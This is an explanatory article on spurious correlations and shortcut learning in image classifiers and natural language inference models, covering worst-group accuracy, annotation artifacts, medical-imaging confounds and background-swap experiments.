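# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and natural language inference models: examples, benchmarks and scores

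## What a spurious correlation is and how classifiers are scored

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a relationship between two quantities where neither causes the other. It arises by chance or because a third factor affects both. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. A program that learns to sort photographs or sentences into categories picks up whatever accompanies the right answer in its training examples, including features that have nothing to do with why the answer is right. For example, most photographs of ducks include water, so a program that has learned to detect water will label most ducks correctly but will mislabel a duck crossing a road.

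Much of the research concerns image classifiers and natural language inference models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another. An image classifier might be given a photograph of a gull against water. An inference model might be given an invented pair of sentences, "A boy is riding a bicycle for the first time" and "The boy has never been on a bicycle". The second sentence contradicts the first and contains the word "never", which *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found to be a strong sign of contradiction in the standard collections of such pairs.

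### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". To build one, developers collect examples with known labels and split them at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters. The developers then use the test set to measure how well the classifier does on examples that played no role in training.

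The standard way of adjusting the parameters is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a penalty, close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Given n training inputs x with their labels y, ERM picks the parameters θ with the lowest average penalty:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

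The formula gives every example the same weight and doesn't refer to birds or backgrounds. Two rules that give the same answers with the same confidence on the training photographs have the same loss, even if one uses the shape of the bill and the other uses the color of the lake. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that when a rule of thumb gives the right output often enough, the loss does little to make a model learn anything harder.

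The random split makes this difficult to notice because test photographs from the same pool as the training photographs contain the same correlations. Such a test set is called in-distribution. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once location no longer went with shape. At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. Testing on images of the original kind can't distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended one.

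### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, defined these labels through the instructions for building their dataset, MultiNLI. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote an entailment, which must be true or fitting whenever the premise holds; a contradiction, which must be false or out of place whenever the premise holds; and a neutral sentence, which the premise neither guarantees nor rules out.

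Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had used nearly the same procedure for the earlier Stanford corpus, SNLI, with photo captions as premises. Their instructions gave the workers a model answer for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so this has to be true.
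- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This may be true, but the caption leaves it open.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

The contradiction depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. Those sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Tying each pair to one photograph removed most of this ambiguity.

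The three labels are defined by how the meanings of the premise and hypothesis relate, so "never" can occur under any of them. Given the boy on the bicycle, "Until now the boy had never ridden a bicycle" is an entailment and "The boy has never ridden a horse" is neutral. "Never" correlates with contradiction because the people who wrote the hypotheses could quickly produce a false sentence by negating the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of the premise "A boy in a large pool" paired with the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool". Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

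### Spurious attributes, core features and groups

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as the bird itself in the gull example or the relation between the two meanings in the sentence pair. A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the label in the data but does not determine it, such as the water or the presence of "never". A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious attribute, such as predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water or "contradiction" whenever "never" appears. It works on most of the data but fails where the correlation does not hold.

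Definitions vary, and some are careless. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. That can't be literally true of the training data, where the problem is that the attribute predicts the label rather well. The other half of the definition is more useful: the same attribute value occurs with more than one label. For example, water appears behind waterbirds and some landbirds, so any rule that predicts a single label from water must get some photographs wrong.

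To find those photographs, researchers group examples by label and spurious attribute. A group is the set of all examples that share one label y and one attribute value a, which Ye and colleagues write as g = (y, a). Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used to build the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

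| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | Waterbirds on water: common, the shortcut gives the right answer | Waterbirds on land: rare, the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| **Landbird** | Landbirds on water: rare, the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Landbirds on land: common, the shortcut gives the right answer |

The two rare cells are the minority groups, where the usual correlation does not hold.

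For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues combine the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word in the hypothesis ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), which gives six groups. The smallest group is entailment with negation, which includes "Until now the boy had never ridden a bicycle".

The sentence case is less symmetrical than the bird case. A water background indicates one label and a land background the other, but although "never" indicates contradiction, its absence doesn't clearly indicate any label. Many contradictions contain no negation (for example, "The pets are sitting on a couch"), since, as Gururangan and colleagues note, even the most telling words are not very frequent. A rule that predicts "contradiction" only when a negation word is present will miss these pairs.

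### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a test set has n examples, of which n_g belong to group g, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to the input x. The accuracy within one group is the share of its examples that the classifier gets right:

$$A_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol **1**[…] stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The two scores that matter for spurious correlations combine these group accuracies in different ways:

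$$A_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, A_g(f) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g} A_g(f)$$

Average accuracy is the percentage of correct answers across all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group, however small that group is.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest expected accuracy a classifier can have on any collection made up of the same groups, whatever their proportions. Suppose a new collection of photographs contains the same four groups in other proportions, such as a survey of town parks with many ducks on lawns. If group g makes up a share q_g of the collection, the classifier's expected accuracy there is the sum of q_g · A_g over the groups. This weighted average cannot fall below the lowest A_g, and it equals the lowest A_g when the collection contains only the worst group. Sagawa and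 colleagues use the same argument in terms of loss, where the worst group is the one with the highest average loss. Their training method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes that loss instead of the overall average. The group with the highest loss is usually also the one with the lowest accuracy, but not always, because loss also depends on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers.

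Worst-group accuracy is a floor only while the kinds of photographs inside each group stay the same. If every land background in the test set is forest, the floor may not hold for gulls in a car park. It also depends on someone having identified the spurious attribute beforehand. If the same photographs were grouped by time of day instead of background, the same classifier might have a quite different worst-group accuracy.

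### Label noise, class imbalance and weak cues

Three other problems can also make a classifier err, and it is easy to mistake them for spurious correlations.

Label noise means that some examples carry the wrong label. Bowman and colleagues measured something close to it in SNLI by having four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs. In 6.8% of these, the majority disagreed with the label of the person who wrote the pair, and in another 2% no label won three of the five votes. They attribute part of the disagreement to real uncertainty about what follows from what, so not all of it is error. A spurious correlation can exist even when every label is correct. The gull on the water is a waterbird, and "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict its premise. Gururangan and colleagues note that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect but skew the sample toward certain kinds of example.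 Correcting labels one by one would therefore not remove the skew.

Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than another. SNLI and MultiNLI have almost no class imbalance, because each worker had to write one hypothesis per label, yet negation words are still associated with the contradiction label. Conversely, a collection with nine landbirds for every waterbird is badly imbalanced, but if half of each kind stands on water, the background doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. A shortcut depends on how the label and the attribute combine, so researchers count the examples for each combination, called a group, and not just for each class.

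A weak cue is a real property of the object being classified, but it isn't enough to identify the object by itself. Plumage color, for example, depends on a bird's species, but some waterbirds and some landbirds are both gray. Geirhos and colleagues treat surface texture similarly, as a real attribute of an animal that becomes a problem when a network identifies the animal by texture alone. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) summarizes a common view of causation, in which a relationship is causal if changing one thing changes the other. This view offers one way to tell a weak cue from a spurious one. Replacing the lake behind a gull with a forest doesn't change the correct label, but changing the gull's plumage and bill enough does, because the picture then shows a different bird.

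The word "never" is a less clear case under this test than the lake. Deleting it from "The boy has never been on a bicycle" changes the label from contradiction to entailment, so the word, together with the premise, helps determine the label. Inferring the label from the word alone is the spurious part. Researchers disagree about how many word correlations should be called spurious.

### When the background is real evidence

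Habitat is hard to classify as spurious because some birds, such as gulls, do live near water. Geirhos and colleagues say of cows on grassland that many opportunities for shortcuts are a consequence of natural relationships, and a birdwatcher who sees a distant gray shape on a lake is right to lean toward a waterbird. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, reserves the term for features that correlate with the target but have "no semantic meaning". This narrower definition would exclude habitat, since where a bird lives is a meaningful fact about it. The guide's example of a feature without such meaning is the weather, which a tank detector had learned to recognize, according to an old legend, because the photographs with tanks and those without came from different days.

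Bell and Wang add that even a correlation that is spurious in the strict statistical sense can be useful. The phase of the moon drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so someone might predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness. In their survey of 287 machine learning papers, only 12 used causation to explain what makes a correlation spurious. Far more gave the reason that it fails to generalize to new data (126 papers) or that it is irrelevant to the task (104), and some gave several reasons. On their account, Waterbirds rests on the assumption that the background is irrelevant. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user expects of the model.

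That seems right, but the notion is not arbitrary, because we can state the task. In the bird case, the task is to name the bird wherever it stands. A classifier that calls a gull on a lawn a landbird because of the grass has failed at that task, even if relying on the background would be sensible on average. If the task were to guess which birds a survey of one particular lake will record, the background would be a legitimate input and average accuracy a reasonable score.

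Bell and Wang also object that researchers who want a correlation to "generalize" rarely specify to which data, and no classifier can do well on every kind. The four groups specify a narrow range of data: any mixture of these birds on these backgrounds.

The task still allows some use of the background. When the bird is blurred, the lake may be the best evidence available. A classifier errs when it lets the background outweigh a clear view of the bird. People also use context, and Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people react faster to objects in expected surroundings. But missing context harms people's answers much less than a network's.

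## Cases found in trained image classifiers

The best-known story about a shortcut involves a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs it had not seen, but failed on a new set taken later. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy day.

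The tank story is probably untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. None can be traced to a first-hand source. The earliest printed version in the collection is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend" and, as Jeff Kaufman notes in *Detecting Tanks*, don't try to source it. Hubert Dreyfus also told the story in a book published the same year, without calling it a legend.

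The tank story most likely began with a question at a conference in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone checked. Gwern guesses that the talk described a real project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. No failure appears in the paper or in Kanal's later recollections. Kanal wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The system also reduced each photograph to pure black and white first, so Gwern doubts that it could have learned overall brightness.

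Gwern quotes the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box, and so one class, at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The resulting classifier was surprisingly good, but a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

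### Shortcuts found by explaining single predictions

Another much-repeated case is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained this flawed classifier to test whether people would notice the shortcut and whether LIME, the paper's explanation method, would help them. LIME approximates a complicated classifier near one input with a simple linear model, which shows which patches of the image counted for or against the answer.

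Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.

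| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Even though they could see both errors, 15 of 27 people with relevant training missed the snow. The explanations seem to have helped a great deal, but no comparison group saw the same pictures twice without them, and some people may have found the pattern on a second look. The experiment is not evidence that a classifier trained in the ordinary way confuses huskies with wolves. Gwern found a 2017 article that retells the case as if it had been an accident.

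The same paper contains an accidental case, in text rather than images. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity in an old collection of newsgroup posts, where headers and author names reveal the topic. It scored 94.0% on the collection's test set and 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. After they removed many of the words that would not generalize, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test set but rose to 69.0% on the websites, so choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have meant picking the one that did worse on the websites.

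The horse classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation was also accidental, and it arose on a major benchmark, PASCAL VOC 2007. Researchers used this collection of 9,963 photographs to compare systems for recognizing 20 kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems on this benchmark: a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local edge patterns across the image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count.

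To see what each system relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score f(x) and passes it back through the system until every pixel p has a share R_p of it:

$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

Pixels with a large positive share counted toward the answer. In pictures of horses, these pixels were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but in some of the same pictures they were mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About 20% of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organizers had downloaded the images automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark, and neither they nor the participants noticed the watermarks for many years.

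When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

The benchmark scores did not show this. PASCAL VOC uses average precision, which is high when a system ranks pictures with the object above those without it.

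| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | What the Fisher vector classifier relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | Copyright tag, hurdles and other riding equipment, sometimes horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | Water at the bottom of the picture |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | The aeroplane, with support from the sky above it |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 | |

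The two systems performed almost equally well on horses. The boat example is more like the gull on the lake, because the Fisher vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested also relied on a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the developers had filled the space around each picture by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts heatmaps into clusters. Changing how they filled the space then strongly affected the network's output. The network also differed from the older system in its training data as well as its design, because the researchers had started from a network already trained on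 other images and then adjusted it on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they come from

A chest X-ray contains traces of where it was taken, such as the lettering in the corners and the contrast the machine produces. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether such traces affect networks that screen for pneumonia. They used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. In several comparisons, the networks did better on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data than on X-rays from elsewhere. A network could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from with very few errors.

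The second finding would be harmless if pneumonia were equally common everywhere. Suppose instead that hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 10 do. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and flags every X-ray from A. Medical studies usually score such rules by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. For a rule with only two possible outputs, this works out as

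$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1 + 300/310 - 700/1690}{2} \approx 0.78$$

where TPR is the share of diseased patients that the rule flags and FPR is the share of healthy patients that it flags. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule therefore looks quite respectable on the pooled test set, although within either hospital its AUC is exactly 0.5, because it gives every patient there the same answer. Gwern quotes a case of this kind that Dan Piponi reported from his own workplace, where hospitals specialized in different injuries and a diagnostic network used the annotations on the X-rays to identify the hospital.

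Many early research teams working on COVID-19 detection took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They applied explanation methods to recent detection systems and found that these relied on confounding factors, which were correlated with the diagnosis in the data, instead of signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

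DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a network at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work there. For example, hospitals commonly X-ray patients who are too ill to stand with a portable machine at the bedside. A network that has learned to recognize bedside X-rays will identify many of the sickest patients in any hospital with that practice, so it will still score well on external tests.

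The problem also depends on who assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes an audit of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Its "detectives" are classifiers for a single technical property, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the property predicts the label and a diagnostic network could use it as a shortcut. This happened with COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not with the other three, which medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the detectives did not test for.

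### Traces of treatment

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out, and the drain is clearly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) found that most of the X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in the collection they studied showed a drain. They also found that a classifier did far worse on the cases without a drain than its overall score suggested.

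A detector would be most useful for patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain. A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and treatment, so a missed pneumothorax is much less likely to harm them. Pneumothorax without a drain is a minority group, in the same sense as in the bird example. The collection's labels recorded only the disease, so the usual scores did not show results for this group separately.

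The gap in performance alone doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because untreated cases may be smaller and harder to see, and even a classifier that ignored drains would then do worse on them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence. It used algorithms that search for subsets of the data on which a model does badly, then compared the model's confidence with and without drains. The model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both men and women. This was true even in patients without a pneumothorax, which the difficulty of untreated cases can't easily explain. Patients with drains still differ from other patients in many ways, though, so adding a drain to an otherwise unchanged X-ray would be a cleaner test.

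Gwern cites press coverage of a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Winkler and colleagues (2019) compared photographs of lesions with and without the purple ink that doctors use to mark suspicious ones, and found that the ink raised a commercial system's estimate of malignancy.

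Gwern is not convinced that relying on a ruler or an ink mark is a fault. Either one shows that a doctor was concerned about the lesion, and using that information may improve the diagnosis if dermatologists keep measuring worrying lesions. Whether it is a fault depends on the task, as with a bird's habitat. A ruler is legitimate evidence when the classifier gives a second opinion after a dermatologist's examination, but it is missing when patients photograph their own skin to find out whether they need an examination.

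### Correlated biomarkers in cancer pathology

In a more recent study, the cue is itself part of the disease. Developers have trained networks to predict a tumor's genetic changes from microscope images of tissue slices, hoping to replace slower and more expensive molecular tests. A team led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas of the University of Warwick tested leading versions of these methods on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, and published the results in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026.

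The University of Warwick's press release for the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives mutations in the BRAF gene as an example. These often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which a tumor accumulates errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognizing tumors with MSI. To check for this, the researchers split the patients into subgroups, such as only those with MSI. Everyone in such a subgroup has the same MSI status, so it can't help predict the mutation. According to the release, accuracy fell substantially within the subgroups.

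Even a good network's performance should fall somewhat within a subgroup, because the subgroup leaves out the easy comparisons between very different tumors. The remaining performance is more useful to know than the size of the fall, because a doctor who already knows that a tumor has MSI needs a prediction that is better than chance among tumors with MSI.

The release also compares the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumor's grade, which is pathologists' rating of how abnormal the cells look. For certain tasks, the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% from the grade alone. The comparison shows how much the networks add to information pathologists already have, even if nobody can say which features the networks used.

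### Looking for risky attributes before training

Researchers made most of these discoveries after training a system, and several required luck. *Data AUDIT* (2023) proposes screening the dataset instead. It scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the make of scanner, for utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute must have both to become a shortcut. A billing code might predict the diagnosis very well, but an image classifier can't use it if the image contains no trace of it.

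Information theory has a standard measure for the first quantity, the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the attribute and the label is zero when the two are independent. In the example of the two hospitals, it is about 0.14 bits, out of the 0.62 bits needed to know the diagnosis with certainty. If both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, a network would gain nothing by recognizing the hospital. *Data AUDIT* checked its screening method against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably picked out artifacts that are nearly invisible to people. The paper also applied the method to a popular dataset of skin lesion images.

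*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the method beyond images under the name G-AUDIT and plots every attribute by its detectability and utility, so that the riskiest ones appear in one corner. The results are hypotheses, because a model might not use an attribute even if it could. The method can also only test attributes that were recorded. A column for "copyright tag" would have exposed the horse problem, but nobody had made one. Genuine symptoms also score high on both scales, so someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which attributes are spurious.

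### How common shortcuts are and how much they matter

A case report establishes that a shortcut occurred in at least one system. The horse tag is the strongest example, because Lapuschkin and colleagues changed only the tag and the classifier's answer changed. Estimating how common such shortcuts are is much harder, because researchers publish striking failures and have little reason to write up datasets where they found none. The audit of COVID-19 collections is a partial exception. One of its four collections was affected, but four are too few to estimate a rate.

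Gwern argues that serious cases are rare, because if dataset bias often made deployed systems useless, people would cite real examples instead of a fictional one about tanks. Gwern also cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on the collection of photographs it was trained on to 36% on another. Despite this large drop, the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

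This is a fair point about systems that fail completely, but the medical systems fail only on some patients. A pneumothorax detector that works on patients with drains may still be of some use on average, and the standard test does not separately count the patients without drains, on whom it fails. The horse tag also went unnoticed for years on a benchmark that many specialists used, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none.

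It is just as hard to tell from a case how large the effect is. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, so a rule based only on tags would find about a fifth of the horses and do no better than chance on the rest. Its average precision could not come close to the classifier's 80.45, so most of that score must come from other cues, such as the hurdles or the horses themselves. Researchers also can't tell from heatmaps and a few edited pictures how many of the tagged horses the classifier would have missed without the tag. They would have to remove the tag from every picture in the test set and count how many answers change.

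## Experiments that change the background, texture or other cues in images

To measure how much a cue matters in general, researchers edit thousands of pictures in the same way. They hold the object fixed, change one cue, such as the background, and count how often the prediction changes. If x̃ is the edited version of picture x, the share of changed predictions is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

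If two versions of an image differ only in one cue, such as the background, then that cue caused any change in the model's prediction. A heatmap or a drop in accuracy at a new hospital can't establish that a cue affected a prediction. In practice, the two versions nearly always differ in other ways too. For example, a gull cut out and pasted onto a forest background also has rough edges and the wrong lighting.

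Most studies report accuracy before and after the edit instead of the share of changed predictions. A 14-point drop in accuracy means at least 14% of predictions changed. The share may be higher, since some edits turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, varied the background without editing the images. They used camera traps, which biologists fix in one place to photograph anything warm or moving that passes. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal.

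Beery and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained it further on images from ten of the camera locations. They then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. The table gives the share of images it misclassified.

| | Familiar locations | New locations |
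|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The species were the same everywhere, so unfamiliar animals can't explain the difference. But each camera recorded its own mix of species, so a network could gain by recognizing the place, as the pneumonia networks could by recognizing the hospital. Cropping cut the gap from 22 points to 11, which fits this explanation. However, cropping also makes the animal larger in the image, and the error rate on crops still more than doubled at new locations. New locations also come with different lighting, viewing angles and sometimes cameras, so the study measures how much worse a classifier does in a new place, not the effect of the background alone. *WildIng* (2026) combines *Terra Incognita* with pictures from the Serengeti to test models on a change of region.

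The paper is also the source of a much-copied illustration. A commercial image service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. The photographs are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such errors are.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) edited the backgrounds of images. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each.

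They separated objects from backgrounds in two ways. To make background-only images, they took the rectangles that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet and either blacked them out or covered them with copies of a strip from the surrounding background. For images that needed the object's outline, they used GrabCut, an algorithm that divides pixels into foreground and background. They then checked the test set by hand and removed images where the outline was very bad or kept much of the old background.

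This produced seven edited versions of each image. The table shows the accuracy of two copies of one network design, ResNet-50, on the original images and three of the edited versions. One copy was trained on only the nine broad classes, using a larger set of ImageNet pictures, and the other was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
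|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background only, object covered by a strip of background | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |

Guessing would give 11.1%, so the nine-class network got a good deal of information from the background alone. Xiao and colleagues subtract the last row from the one above it to measure how much a misleading background hurts accuracy when the object is in plain view. They call this difference the background gap, and it is 14.3 points for the nine-class network and 6.0 points for the other. Across all the designs they tested, the gap ranged from 13 to 22 points for networks trained on nine classes and from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

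The same-class images control for the effects of pasting. The network trained on all of ImageNet scores 19.9 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the original photographs. But it loses 13.9 of those points even when the new background comes from the right class, presumably because of rough edges and objects that don't fit their new surroundings. Comparing random backgrounds only with the originals would therefore make the effect of the background's class look more than three times as large as it is. Any dataset made by pasting, including Waterbirds, needs this kind of control.

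Covering the object also leaves a clue to its class, because the rectangle still shows the object's approximate size, and fish tend to fill a different share of the picture than insects. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a model trained only on objects against black, which had therefore learned nothing about backgrounds. It still scored about 23% on the background-only images, so some of the 43.6% may reflect object size.

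The paper's most quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects are vulnerable to an adversarial background, meaning that at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, because each object was tested against many backgrounds. Even the most effective insect background fooled the network on only 52% of the other objects, and most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

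Xiao and colleagues also reported that standard models need the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted an image if the model classified the original correctly but failed once the object was on a random background. The count doesn't control for the effect of pasting the object onto a new background, so it includes images that the model would have got wrong on any new background, and 35% is better read as an upper estimate.

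Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the label. On random backgrounds, this model was 17.3 points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across all the test sets that contained the object. It was somewhat less accurate than the other model on the original photographs, where the background is informative.

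Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the background-only images and also had smaller background gaps. They extracted more from the background but were less easily misled by it. It isn't clear why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap so much. Xiao and colleagues tried training with finer classes, which reduced it by only 2.3 points, and with more pictures, which made no noticeable difference. (Ranking training methods by their ImageNet-9 scores is a separate use, for which the dataset has proved less suitable.)

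*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) grades scenes by how far they are in meaning from the object, instead of treating them only as matching or mismatched, and finds that recognition declines steadily as that distance grows. It also tests objects without any scene, using a black background, which is itself unusual, a plain white one, and random noise in which coarse variation is stronger than fine variation, as in natural photographs.

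### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

Texture is a weak cue more than a spurious one, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed texture by testing people and networks on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The networks did much worse than the people. But they had been trained on photographs, not silhouettes, so the unfamiliar format alone might have explained the gap. The researchers therefore made images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

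They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 photographs of textures, such as fur or a mass of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined pairs using style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout resembles one picture and its fine local patterns resemble another. This gave 1,280 cue-conflict images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50's top answer for that image was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

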